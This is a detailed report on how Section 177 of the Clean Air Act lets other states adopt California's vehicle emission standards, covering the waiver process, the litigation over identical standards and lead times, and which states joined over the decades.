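# State adoption of California's vehicle emission standards under Section 177, and what it implies for state frontier AI rules

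## How federal law lets California set vehicle rules and other states copy them

Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, lets a state adopt California's emission standards for new vehicles in place of the federal ones. No state except California may write its own, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of rules, the federal set and California's. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of the new cars and light trucks registered nationwide in 2023, and about a quarter of the new heavy vehicles.

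In 1967, Congress made federal law override state vehicle emission standards, which lawyers call preemption, but allowed California to seek an exemption. In 1977, it let other states adopt their own standards if they copied California's. Before any state can enforce a California standard, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California a waiver, which exempts the standard from preemption.

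### Preemption and the California exception

California's legislature ordered air quality standards for vehicle emissions in 1959, and in 1966 a state board adopted the country's first tailpipe limits, on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, according to the *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The state formed CARB in 1967 by merging the board that set those limits with another bureau, and CARB has written California's vehicle standards ever since.

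Congress first authorized the federal health department to set vehicle emission standards in 1965. The law had no clause on whether states could set their own, and several began to. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the department, had already warned a Senate subcommittee that if Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia each passed a different law, anyone designing engines to satisfy them all would go mad. According to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, in 1967 the carmakers asked for a single national standard and the health department asked Congress to preempt the states outright. A House committee accepted the industry's main practical point, that manufacturers settle their designs long before production and so need clear and consistent answers early. Congress then barred every state from adopting or enforcing emission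 standards for new motor vehicles. That ban is now Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act.

The exception for California nearly failed. Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, proposed the waiver. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who spoke for the carmakers in the House, responded with an amendment to make federal rules prevail in California too. A House committee removed the waiver, but the full House restored it by a wide margin after California's members of both parties fought for it together, according to Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*. Ronald Reagan, then the state's governor, praised their unity.

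California's case rested on its own need and on its usefulness to the rest of the country. The Senate committee found that no other state had shown circumstances bad enough, and different enough from the rest of the country, to justify stricter standards. Murphy argued that California would test control devices and the whole country would benefit from the results. When carmakers and parts makers challenged a waiver a decade later, the D.C. Circuit described California's intended role as "a kind of laboratory for innovation" in *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). Congress knew that a second standard would add to the industry's costs, but judged that manufacturers could manage one variation, though not fifty.

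The waiver clause covers any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. California is the only state that had done so, though the clause doesn't name it.

### The waiver test

Under Section 209(b), California must first determine that its standards, taken "in the aggregate", protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal standards do. After public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the EPA must grant the waiver unless it makes one of three findings. The first is that California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, meaning roughly that it had no rational basis. The second is that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The third is that the standards are inconsistent with Section 202(a), which governs the EPA's own vehicle standards. In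 practice the EPA treats the third as a test of feasibility, which the standards pass if the technology exists and manufacturers have time to install it, or if manufacturers have time to develop it without excessive cost.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977 to let California's standards be judged together. The 1967 text had required each standard to qualify separately. Congress relaxed this because engine controls that reduce one pollutant can increase another, so a tight limit on the first can require a looser limit on the second.

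Most arguments about car rules fall outside the three grounds for denying a waiver. The EPA may not refuse one because it thinks the rule is unwise or that cleaner air isn't worth the rule's cost. In a 1975 waiver decision, the EPA administrator wrote that he would feel obliged to approve a California approach that he might be unable to adopt federally. Opponents of a waiver carry the burden of proof. EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* (2024), the decision on California's latest car rule, repeats this reading of the law and responds to commenters who called it "hyper-deference" to one state.

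The EPA concluded in 1993 that when it rules on a waiver, it may not consider what happens if other states copy the standard. Its formal review is limited to California. *EPA Grants California's Waivers for Clean Cars and Clean Trucks* (Legal Planet, 2024) reports that when the agency granted waivers in December 2024, it pointed to the South Coast and San Joaquin Valley air basins, which have some of the worst air in the country. A decision that can end up governing some 40% of the national car market therefore depends legally on air quality in places like Los Angeles and Fresno. Carmakers can fairly complain that nobody in the waiver proceeding has to weigh the larger effect. The reply is that Congress weighed it in 1977, when it allowed other states to adopt California's standards.

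The EPA has seldom denied California a waiver. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967 and only one denial, in 2008, of California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. That count of denials looks too low, since the National Academies list several full or partial denials between 1971 and 1975. Even so, delay has been a more common problem than denial. In August 1990 California requested a waiver for onboard diagnostic systems, which detect failing emission controls, beginning with 1994 models. The EPA did not answer until October 1996. Until the EPA grants a waiver, neither California nor any state that has copied the standard can enforce it.

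### What Congress added in 1977

By the mid-1970s, many states were struggling to meet federal air quality standards by the Clean Air Act's deadlines, and preemption kept them from regulating emissions from new cars, a large source of the pollution. They asked Congress for the right to use California's cleaner standards. The House committee that drafted the clause agreed that preemption was an obstacle to public health, and to jobs and growth in the areas with the dirtiest air. But it still wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules, so it let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own. The committee reasoned that carmakers already had to build vehicles to California's standards, so having to sell the same vehicles in other states should not burden them unduly.

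The resulting text, Section 177, is a few lines long. A state may adopt and enforce a California standard for a given model year (a manufacturer's yearly production run, which usually starts in the calendar year before the one it carries) on these conditions:

- The EPA has granted California a waiver for the standard for that model year.
- The state's standard is identical to California's. This is the identical-standards condition.
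- California and the state each adopt the standard at least two years before the model year begins.
- The state is eligible, meaning that it has an EPA-approved plan for bringing areas with polluted air up to federal air quality standards.

A joining state is one that has adopted at least one California standard on these terms. As the EPA has noted, nothing in Section 177 requires such a state to get its own authorization from the agency. The House committee made clear that the agency also cannot order a state to join.

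Congress enacted Section 177 in August 1977 and tightened it once, in November 1990, according to the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* (2001). (The Congressional Research Service mistakenly gives 1990 as the date of the opt-in itself.) Since the amendment, a state that adopts California's standards may not restrict the sale of a vehicle that California has certified, or do anything that would create a "third vehicle", one that differs from the California version. Carmakers and states have gone to court several times over how closely a state's rules must match California's.

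### The California rules that recur

California's low-emission vehicle (LEV) standards, which CARB first adopted in 1990, limit smog-forming pollution from cars and light trucks. They mostly set fleet averages, so a manufacturer may sell both dirtier and cleaner models as long as its new vehicles in the state together meet an average that falls from year to year. CARB has tightened the standards in numbered rounds. The fourth, LEV IV, covers model years 2026 to 2035, according to CARB's *Low-emission Vehicle Regulation*.

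The ZEV mandate began in the same 1990 package. It requires a set share of each manufacturer's vehicle sales to be zero-emission vehicles, as the rule defines them. The original schedule for large manufacturers was 2% in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. CARB dropped the first two steps in 1996, and in 1998 it began giving partial credit for very clean cars that still burned gasoline. CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* lists many such revisions. States that joined the mandate were therefore copying a rule that California kept changing.

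The greenhouse gas standards originated in a 2002 California law, the first of its kind in any state. CARB adopted them in 2004 for vehicles from model year 2009 on. The EPA denied the waiver in 2008 and, under a new administration, granted it in 2009. Once similar federal limits existed, CARB let carmakers comply with California's standards by meeting the federal ones.

Advanced Clean Cars I (ACC I), from 2012, combined a third round of LEV limits on smog-forming pollutants and greenhouse gases with a revised ZEV mandate. Its requirements tightened in steps through model year 2025. Advanced Clean Cars II (ACC II), from 2022, pairs LEV IV with a much steeper ZEV mandate, which rises from 35% of sales in model year 2026 to 68% in 2030 and 100% in 2035. Plug-in hybrids can meet up to a fifth of a manufacturer's obligation. ACC II did not amend the tailpipe limits on greenhouse gases, which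 stay at their 2025 level, although its supporters often present it as a climate measure.

Two further rules cover trucks. Advanced Clean Trucks (ACT) requires manufacturers to make zero-emission trucks a rising share of their sales from model year 2024 to 2035. According to ACT Research's *Trucking Regulations*, an industry summary, five states that adopted the rule start one model year after California. The Omnibus low-NOx rule limits heavy-duty engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. The EPA waived preemption for the Omnibus rule in December 2024, after the first model year covered by the waiver, 2024, had begun (EPA 2025). The waiver also covers later model years.

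### One rule from vote to model year

ACC II illustrates the timing of these steps. *California Enacts World-Leading Plan to Achieve 100 Percent Zero-Emission Vehicles by 2035* (Office of the Governor of California, 2022) gives the date of CARB's vote. The EPA's decision and the published notice, *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* (EPA, 2025), give the dates of the state's approval and the federal proceeding. The deadline for joining states follows from the two-year condition.

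| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 25, 2022 | CARB votes for ACC II |
| November 30, 2022 | California's Office of Administrative Law approves the text |
| May 22, 2023 | CARB asks the EPA for a waiver |
| December 26, 2023 | The EPA announces the request and invites comment |
| End of 2023, at the latest | Joining states that want to start with model year 2026 adopt their own identical regulations |
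| January 10, 2024 | The EPA holds a public hearing |
| December 17, 2024 | The EPA's administrator signs the waiver |
| January 6, 2025 | The EPA publishes notice of the waiver |
| Model year 2026 | The first vehicles under the rule |

Almost 28 months passed between CARB's vote and the waiver, and the joining states could not wait that long. New York, for example, has applied California standards since model year 1993, according to CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2021). Even if the 2026 model year began as late as January 1, 2026 (carmakers usually start earlier), New York had to finish its own ACC II regulation by the end of 2023 to cover that year. At that point, the EPA had only just opened California's waiver request for comment. A state in this position adopts rules that it did not write, cannot change, and cannot enforce until the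 EPA decides on California's request.

For decades that risk was small, because the EPA nearly always approved the waiver in the end. In 2025, however, Congress took the new step of revoking the waiver for ACC II under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority. The EPA had stated in its notice that the waiver was not a "rule" and that the act did not apply to it, and CARB calls the revocation illegal. A California standard therefore governs cars sold in another state only if that state adopts it and the federal government continues to permit it.

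## What a state may and may not change when it copies California

Under the U.S. Code, a joining state's standards must be "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted" for the model year they cover. That phrase is the entire identical-standards condition, and carmakers and northeastern states spent most of the 1990s in court over it. They fought first over what counts as a California standard, and later over what happens to a state's copy when California drops the original.

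In October 1991, twelve states from Virginia to Maine, along with the District of Columbia, pledged to adopt California's new LEV program because cars were a major cause of their smog. By early 1994, only New York and Massachusetts had issued regulations. The others were waiting to see whether New York's regulations, the test case, would survive.

### Cars without the gasoline

New York adopted the LEV standards for cars and light trucks in May 1992. It left out the other half of California's plan, which required cleaner gasoline with less sulfur, because it judged the fuel rules not cost-effective. Two trade associations, one for American carmakers and one for foreign ones, sued. They argued that a state that copied only the car rules had not copied California, because a car's exhaust depends on its fuel as well as its emission controls.

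In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the state did not have to copy California's fuel rules. The court read the condition in Section 177 literally, as applying to standards "for which a waiver has been granted". California had never needed a waiver for its gasoline, because a separate clause of the Clean Air Act exempts the state's fuel rules. The carmakers argued that this exemption was an automatic waiver, but the court answered that nobody had "granted" one. New York also could not have used Section 177 to copy the fuel rules. It would have had to ask the EPA for approval under the fuel clause.

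The condition did cover the test procedures. California let carmakers certify their cars using the cleaner gasoline, and New York copied that procedure, so the same car could pass the same test in both states. But the gasoline sold in New York would contain more sulfur, and the carmakers claimed that this would force them to modify the cars. The appeals court left that claim for trial. The district court later dismissed the claim without a trial, according to a 1996 Second Circuit ruling in the same dispute, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*.

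None of this settled how much of a California program a state may leave out. New York's regulation omitted medium-duty vehicles, which California's covered. The Second Circuit noted the gap in 1994 and did not treat it as a violation. Massachusetts omitted the fleet averages because it preferred to let buyers choose which kinds of California cars were sold. Carmakers sued there too, but in the First Circuit's *American Automobile v. Commissioner, MA EPA*, decided later in 1994, neither side argued that the state had to include the averages. The Congressional Research Service describes the joining states as having adopted "some subset" of California's standards. A state appears to be safe if it adopts one program and not another, but it is not safe if it changes a number within a program.

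### The third vehicle

A state could in theory copy California's limits word for word and still, through its own tests or penalties, push carmakers into building a different car. In October 1990, House and Senate negotiators added a ban on state actions that have this effect, known as the third-vehicle ban, which neither chamber's bill had contained. The only reason their report gave was the burden on manufacturers.

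Together, the ban and the identical-standards condition let a state choose only between the federal standards and California's. A state that adopts ACC II cannot lower its 35% ZEV share for model year 2026 to 20% or raise it to 50%. A state also cannot keep the federal tailpipe limits and add a small ZEV quota of its own.

The carmakers argued that the ZEV mandate violated the 1990 amendment, which forbids a joining state to limit sales of cars that California has certified. A quota for electric cars, they said, limits sales of all other cars. The district court agreed, but the Second Circuit reversed. It reasoned that a manufacturer could sell as many gasoline cars as it liked if it also sold enough ZEVs or bought credits from a company that had, so the quota shut out no type of car. The carmakers' reading would also have meant that a state violated Section 177 by copying California's quota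 exactly, as Section 177 requires.

The carmakers also argued that electric cars would need stronger heaters in New York than in California, which would make them third vehicles. The court replied that New York didn't require any particular heater, so fitting stronger ones would be a marketing choice. It did not decide what would happen if a cold climate forced changes to the emission controls themselves or left the car unable to perform its basic function.

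Beyond the identical-standards condition, the ban therefore mostly limits how a state enforces its standards. For example, a state may not use imprecise tests to check compliance, or demand repairs so burdensome that carmakers would in effect have to redesign the vehicle. The judges thought it possible that a state could never violate the ban if it copied California's standards exactly and enforced them no more harshly than California does.

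### Adopting early and counting two years

New York adopted its regulation seven months before the EPA granted California's waiver in January 1993. The carmakers objected that a state may copy only a standard "for which a waiver has been granted". The Second Circuit held that a state may adopt the standard before the waiver is granted but must wait for the waiver to enforce it. Early adoption even helps manufacturers, since they learn sooner what is coming. The judges called the complaint about uncertainty "a bit disingenuous", given that the EPA almost always approved California's requests. This holding later let joining states adopt ACC II before its waiver.

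New York lost on the two-year notice period. Its regulation took effect on May 28, 1992, and was supposed to apply from model year 1995. General Motors showed that it would start building all its 1995 models before May 28, 1994. New York and the EPA wanted to count the two years separately for each engine family, a group of vehicles with the same emission controls, so that the standards would still apply to families whose production began after that date. The Second Circuit rejected this approach and held that a model year starts for the whole industry at once. It reasoned in part that fleet averages and credit trading would become unworkable if one company's cars were under two sets of rules. The court blocked New York's standards for model year 1995 for every manufacturer.

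Six months later the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reached the opposite result on nearly the same facts. Massachusetts had adopted its rules on January 31, 1992, and two carmakers began producing 1995 models less than two years later. The court accepted the EPA's method of counting by engine family and declined to block the rules. It had less reason to worry about fleet averages because Massachusetts had dropped them. It also noted that a car not held to the standards may keep polluting in the state for years.

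The conflict is narrower than it looks, because the First Circuit ruled only on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case proceeds. The carmakers had also failed to raise their best argument in time, which was that the EPA's definition appeared in an advisory circular rather than a regulation. They had withdrawn their claims about fuel, early adoption and the third vehicle after losing two of them in New York, so the First Circuit never decided those. Still, because the two courts read "commencement" differently, a new car could be subject to California's standards in Boston but not in Albany for one model year. A cautious state would therefore adopt the standards well before the earliest date production could start.

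### Who decides whether a state joins

In August 1993, while most of the region was still undecided, Maine, Maryland and Massachusetts asked a commission of northeastern states to recommend California's program for the whole region. The 1990 amendments had created the commission, which consisted of the governors of the twelve states and the mayor of Washington, D.C., and could recommend measures against ozone, the main ingredient of smog, by majority vote. Ozone and the chemicals that form it drift northeast along the coast, so each state's air depends on what the states upwind do. The commission recommended the program in February 1994, with Virginia, Delaware, New Jersey and New Hampshire voting against it, and the EPA turned the recommendation into a binding rule.

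Virginia and associations of carmakers and dealers sued. The EPA argued that states had a choice because any of them could submit a substitute plan. But the California program would cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 4% by 2005 and of volatile organic compounds, the other main ingredient of ozone, by about 2%. A substitute plan had to cut them by 14.1% and 13%, in addition to every measure that the EPA considered practicable. In *Virginia v. EPA* (1997), Judge Randolph concluded for the D.C. Circuit that only a very foolish state would regard this as a real alternative, and treated the rule as an order to adopt California's program.

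Randolph held that the EPA had no power to give that order. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency generally sets air quality goals and the states choose how to reach them. The clause on the governors' commission let the EPA impose particular measures, but not this one. Congress had forbidden the EPA to tighten the federal car standards before model year 2004, and had left each state to decide whether to use California's instead. The agency could not get around both provisions by making twelve states adopt the stricter standards. The EPA insisted that the states would be choosing for themselves, but Randolph noted that it had also told the court, when defending the commission's constitutionality, that the final decision was the EPA's alone.

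The National Low Emission Vehicle program, which took effect in 1998, addressed the remaining upwind problem through a bargain between carmakers and states. Carmakers volunteered to sell cars cleaner than federal standards required, starting with 1999 models in the Northeast and 2001 models in the rest of the country outside California. In exchange, participating northeastern states agreed to accept those cars in place of California-certified ones for several years. New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont stayed out and kept California's standards. When the EPA issued its next round of federal standards in the Federal Register (2000), it judged the program successful and built on the technology it had produced.

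For a while, then, the country had cars built to a third set of standards. No state could have imposed those standards under Section 177, and the EPA could not have imposed them before 2004. They existed because the manufacturers consented to them, knowing that more states might otherwise choose California's standards.

### When California drops a rule

New York's ZEV mandate had survived the 1994 case as an exact copy of California's. When California repealed its quotas for model years 1998 to 2002, New York kept its own, and the carmakers sued again.

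New York argued that its quota for zero-emission cars was an enforcement mechanism, which states may set for themselves, rather than an emission standard. The district court agreed, but the Second Circuit did not in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill*, decided in August 1998. It reasoned that an enforcement mechanism, such as periodic testing, checks whether cars comply with a limit, while the quota's only purpose was to lower emissions. The quota was therefore a standard, and federal law preempted it unless it matched California's. California had repealed its quota, and "Other states cannot opt-in to a California standard that no longer exists," the court wrote. The EPA had granted a waiver for California's quota and had not yet formally approved the repeal, but that made no difference because California was no longer enforcing the quota.

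The ruling follows from the bargain behind Section 177. If New York had won, carmakers might have had to build cars for New York that California no longer required. New York's quota also left out medium-duty vehicles. The court worried that if it upheld the quota, another state might revive California's abandoned version with those vehicles included, which would create at least four sets of rules.

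California had replaced its electric-car quotas with agreements in which seven large carmakers promised to put a limited number of ZEVs on sale in the state, and California promised to help with infrastructure. Massachusetts responded by rewriting its regulation to require from the carmakers what they had promised California, without taking on California's side of the deal. The First Circuit asked the EPA for its opinion, and the agency supported Massachusetts, partly because it saw signs that California and the carmakers had wanted an arrangement that other states could not copy.

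Chief Judge Torruella (2000), in *Association of International Automobile Manufacturers v. Commissioner, Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection*, still ruled against Massachusetts. He held that an agreement companies enter voluntarily is not a "standard", so there was no California standard for the new regulation to match. He accepted that this could keep other states from following California's actual practice, and said that only Congress could change it. If California makes a voluntary agreement with companies instead of setting a standard, the states that follow California therefore have no standard to copy.

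### Fixed copies, automatic copies and chosen years

After *Cahill*, a state that copies California has to decide how to handle later amendments. It can adopt the California regulation as it stood on a certain date. Its officials then know exactly what they have approved, but they must start a new rulemaking whenever California amends the regulation and they want to adopt the changes. Until they finish, carmakers can argue that the state's text is no longer identical to California's. The two-year notice period, read literally, also applies to each amended version, which protects carmakers when California tightens a standard but makes little sense when it relaxes one.

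A state can instead adopt California's regulation "as amended", so that each change carries over automatically. This keeps the two texts identical, but the state can no longer reject a particular change. It may also conflict with the state's constitution, since many states restrict how far lawmakers can delegate future decisions to an outside body such as CARB, which answers to California. Washington State's law takes a middle course by directing the state's environmental agency to amend its rules from time to time to stay consistent with California's. The agency must make these updates, but each one still goes through a local procedure.

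A state has more freedom to choose which model years it covers than to change the standards themselves. Section 177 lets it adopt standards "for any model year", and the requirement to match California applies year by year. When Colorado and Delaware adopted ACC II in 2023, both took the ZEV mandate only for model years 2027 through 2032. In each state, the required share would rise from 43% to 82%, and the mandate would then lapse before reaching California's 100%. Neither state could have set 82% as its target for 2035, because California requires 100% that year. The cases from the 1990s did not test this kind of partial adoption, but it fits the text of the statute better than a rule that a state must adopt every year or none.

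A state can postpone the strictest requirements by choosing which model years to adopt, but it cannot go beyond California's standards in any year.

### A level that only California can move

Raether (2020), in *Commandeering, Preemption, and Vehicle Emissions Regulation Post-Murphy v. NCAA*, describes the federal standards as both a floor and a ceiling for every state except California, where they are only a floor. A state that adopts California's standards still has a floor and a ceiling, but CARB sets them instead of the federal government. When CARB changes its standards, the state can follow or return to the federal rules.

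Having two standards instead of fifty saves carmakers testing and disputes over the results, as well as engineering work. Carmakers must have prototypes of each model tested before they sell it. Regulators later test cars borrowed from the public and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. If fifty states set slightly different limits, a model could fail in any of them, and carmakers could have to argue over fifty sets of test results. With identical standards and test procedures, a car that passes for California passes in every joining state.

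That argument is stronger for tailpipe limits than for sales quotas, because a car that meets a tailpipe limit in Los Angeles also meets it in Buffalo. A ZEV quota applies to sales in each state, so a manufacturer that has found enough buyers in California must also find enough in New York, where winters are colder and chargers may be scarcer. The Second Circuit treated finding those buyers as the carmakers' responsibility. That was a sound reading of the statute, but it means that an identical rule can impose quite different costs in different states, and that a joining state cannot adjust the quota to its own market.

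The main objection to the design is that CARB writes the rules for the cars New Yorkers can buy, but New Yorkers have no vote for the California officials who appoint and oversee it. Defenders can reply that New York chose to join, through its own regulators, and that *Virginia v. EPA* keeps the federal government from making that choice for any state. This is a good answer for the initial decision, but a much weaker one when California later changes a rule that other states have already built into their air quality plans. New York in 1998 and Massachusetts in 2000 wanted to go on requiring electric cars, but they had no say in California's decision to stop and had to stop as well.

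## Which states joined and how the choice came to follow party lines

For most of the 1990s, New York and Massachusetts were the only states applying California's standards. Vermont followed with model year 2000, then Maine and Pennsylvania with model year 2001, according to CARB's December 2021 table. Seven more states and the District of Columbia joined between 2004 and 2010, when California's greenhouse gas standards were new. After Delaware in 2010, no state joined until Colorado in 2018. Minnesota, Nevada, Virginia and New Mexico had joined by 2022.

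The table gives the first model year of each rule in each state and the state's share of 2020 national sales of new cars and light trucks.

| State | Share of US sales | LEV limits on smog-forming pollutants | Greenhouse gas limits | ZEV mandate before ACC II | ACC II | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11.0% | 1992 | 2009 | 1990 | 2026 | 2024 |
| New York | 6.1% | 1993 | 2009 | 1993 | 2026 | 2025 |
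| Massachusetts | 2.1% | 1995 | 2009 | 1995 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Vermont | 0.3% | 2000 | 2009 | 2000 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Maine | 0.4% | 2001 | 2009 | 2001 | – | – |
| Pennsylvania | 3.9% | 2001 | 2009 | – | – | – |
| Connecticut | 1.0% | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 | – | – |
| Rhode Island | 0.3% | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Washington | 1.7% | 2009 | 2009 | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Oregon | 1.0% | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | 2026 | 2025 |
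| New Jersey | 3.5% | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Maryland | 1.9% | 2011 | 2011 | 2011 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Delaware | 0.3% | 2014 | 2014 | – | 2027 | – |
| Colorado | 1.5% | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Minnesota | 1.5% | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | – | – |
| Nevada | 0.8% | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | – | – |
| Virginia | 2.3% | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | – | – |
| New Mexico | not listed | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

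The sales shares and most of the dates for the rules before ACC II come from CARB's 2021 table, and the truck dates for the joining states come from ACT Research. Apadula's *The Advanced Clean Cars II Controversy* reviews the car rules state by state. CARB's table omits the District of Columbia, which adopted California's standards in 2008, for model year 2012, and added ACC II from model year 2027.

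Some of the early dates make the rules seem to have applied sooner than they did. CARB dates the ZEV mandate to 1990 in California and 1993 in New York, but California repealed the earliest quotas before any took effect. For Pennsylvania, CARB gives 2001, while the Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards* gives 2008. Pennsylvania had joined the National LEV bargain, so carmakers could sell the national cars there in the years between.

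### Cleaner cars without the electric ones

In the 1990s the northeastern states wanted cars that met California's standards because of smog, but many did not want California's electric-car quota, the zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate. In 1994 the governors' commission sent the EPA a plan that would have made new cars 70% cleaner, starting with the 1999 models. The states did not ask for what the Los Angeles Times (1994) called the most controversial component of California's program, almost certainly the ZEV mandate.

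Pennsylvania, which had the largest car market of any joining state except New York, never added the ZEV mandate. J. J. Keller's *Vehicle Technology* (2026), a chart of state regulations, lists Pennsylvania rules for smog-forming pollutants and greenhouse gases but none for ZEVs or trucks. Washington and Delaware also began with only the pollutant limits, but Washington adopted a ZEV mandate in 2021 and Delaware adopted one with ACC II in 2023.

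Maine instead singled out the ZEV mandate for legislative review. The Maine Legislature's *Public Law Chapter 245*, from 2005, classifies any rule containing a ZEV mandate as "major substantive", which means the agency must submit it to the legislature before final adoption. The law also required the state's environmental agency to evaluate every year whether California's standards were still worth enforcing, compared with the federal ones.

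### The greenhouse gas wave

California's 2002 climate law gave other states a new reason to join. The federal government had no greenhouse gas limits for cars, so a state that wanted them had to copy California's. Eleven states adopted California's limits from 2004 through 2007, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment. New Jersey, Connecticut, Washington and Maryland did so by statute, and the other seven through agency rules.

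Carmakers fought the adoptions in state capitals and mostly lost. The Lawrence Journal-World's *West Coast states unite on car standards* describes Oregon and Washington preparing to adopt the standards in 2005 despite the industry's lobbying. With those two states, California's limits would apply along the Pacific coast from Canada to Mexico.

Republican as well as Democratic governors supported California's standards. Mother Earth News named two Republicans, George Pataki of New York and Arnold Schwarzenegger of California, among the governors who took global warming more seriously than President Bush and Congress did. When Bush's EPA refused California a waiver in December 2007, Schwarzenegger promised to sue. By then twelve other states had adopted the standards, PBS (2007) reported, and the governors of Arizona, Colorado, Florida and Utah, two Democrats and two Republicans, said they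 planned to.

Arizona, Colorado, Florida and Utah had all voted for Bush in 2004, while all but one of the twelve states that had already adopted the standards, New Mexico, had voted for John Kerry. So by 2007 adoption already largely followed the presidential vote, even though governors of both parties were choosing to join. Arizona and Florida later wrote rules and then repealed them, Colorado did not adopt the standards until 2018, and Utah never did.

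### Arizona, Florida and New Mexico

Arizona's rule began with an executive order on climate change from Governor Janet Napolitano, a Democrat. Her advisory group unanimously recommended the rule. Government Fleet reported the state's projection that greenhouse gas emissions would otherwise rise by 140% between 1990 and 2020, with vehicles producing about 40% of them. The Republican legislature passed a bill to stop state agencies from regulating greenhouse gas emissions without its approval. Napolitano vetoed the bill as micromanagement, according to FenderBender's *Arizona governor vetoes attempt to block emissions regulations*. Her environmental agency adopted the rule in 2008.

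Napolitano left office in January 2009. Her successor, the Republican Jan Brewer, ordered a review, and by March 2011 the agency was proposing to repeal the rule. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Arizona* (2011), the agency's reasons were that new federal standards resembled California's and that the ZEV mandate was too costly or impractical for Arizona. A spokesman for Brewer denied that her doubts about climate science had decided the matter. Fischer (2011), in *Brewer moves to scrap regulations requiring residents to purchase lower polluting vehicles*, reported that an economist working for the manufacturers put the cost at $6,000 or more per vehicle. In 2008 the agency had estimated about $1,100, which fuel savings would more than repay.

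A state review council approved the repeal by five votes to one, according to Fox News' *Arizona to dump California emissions rulebook*. The council criticized the agency for submitting no data or models on the rule's economic effects. The agency's director attributed the recommendation to "a very clear message" from the legislature that Arizona should not be stricter than the federal government. The federal standards had become stricter, which gave the agency some basis for the repeal, but the director's account suggests that the decision did not result from a cost study.

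Florida's rule never took effect. Governor Charlie Crist, then a Republican, ordered his environmental department in July 2007 to copy California's standards. A year later, the Republican legislature required lawmakers to ratify any such rule before it could take effect. The Florida Legislature's *2012 Florida Statutes* (2012) applies the same condition to every later modification. Florida needed both that vote and California's waiver before the two-year lead time could begin.

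The legislature's rule-review staff then objected to the rule's text. The Florida Joint Administrative Procedures Committee's *Report on DEP Rule 62-285.400* (2009) concluded that the rule violated the state constitution, because parts of California's regulation let CARB's executive officer approve future exceptions. If that official approved an alternative test for some model of car, the exception would automatically become Florida law. The environmental department replied that Section 177 required identical standards. Both arguments had some merit. On the committee's reading, Florida violated its own constitution by copying California's rule as closely as federal law required.

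Florida's legislature never ratified the rule. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Low Emission Vehicle (LEV) Standards* records an administrative repeal on February 16, 2012, under Governor Rick Scott, also a Republican. Crist was a Republican when he ordered the rule, though he left the party in 2010, and Republicans controlled the legislature throughout. Party labels alone therefore cannot account for Florida's reversal, which came after a different kind of Republican became governor.

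New Mexico's departure is harder to date. PBS counted it as an adopting state in 2007, under the Democratic governor Bill Richardson, but it was missing from CARB's lists by 2021. It returned in 2022 under another Democratic governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham.

### From Colorado to ACC II and ACT

No state joined for eight years after Delaware because joining offered little gain on greenhouse gases. From 2009, the Obama administration, California and the carmakers aligned the federal and Californian limits. In 2018, the Trump administration announced that the federal limits for model years 2022 to 2025 were too strict. John Hickenlooper, Colorado's Democratic governor, ordered his state to adopt California's limits, and regulators approved the rule that November. They added the ZEV mandate in 2019.

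The next adoptions had an uncertain legal basis at first, because the EPA had withdrawn the waiver for California's greenhouse gas limits and ZEV mandate in 2019 and did not restore it until March 2022. When Minnesota, Nevada and Virginia adopted the rules in 2021, CARB marked the relevant model years as tentative in its table. The states were counting on California to regain its authority before model year 2025.

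By the end of 2023, eleven states and the District of Columbia had adopted ACC II. Apadula lists ten of the states, and Rhode Island was the eleventh. All of them had already adopted California's earlier standards. Connecticut proposed the rule in 2023 but withdrew it. Pennsylvania, Maine, Minnesota, Nevada and Virginia did not adopt it either. Based on the sales shares in CARB's 2021 table, California and ten of its followers had about 30% of the national car market, and New Mexico added slightly to that share.

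The ten states that adopted ACT are the same ones that adopted ACC II, minus Delaware. Together with California, they had roughly 27% of the national market for medium and heavy vehicles and 37% of the zero-emission trucks in service, according to CALSTART's *Assessing the Impact of ACT and ACF Through 2030* (2024).

### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen states

CARB's table of August 2021 listed fourteen joining states, and its December table added Nevada and Virginia, for a total of sixteen, which is also the Climate Group's count. New Mexico's return raised the total to seventeen, the figure the Congressional Research Service used in 2025. Adding either California or the District of Columbia gives eighteen.

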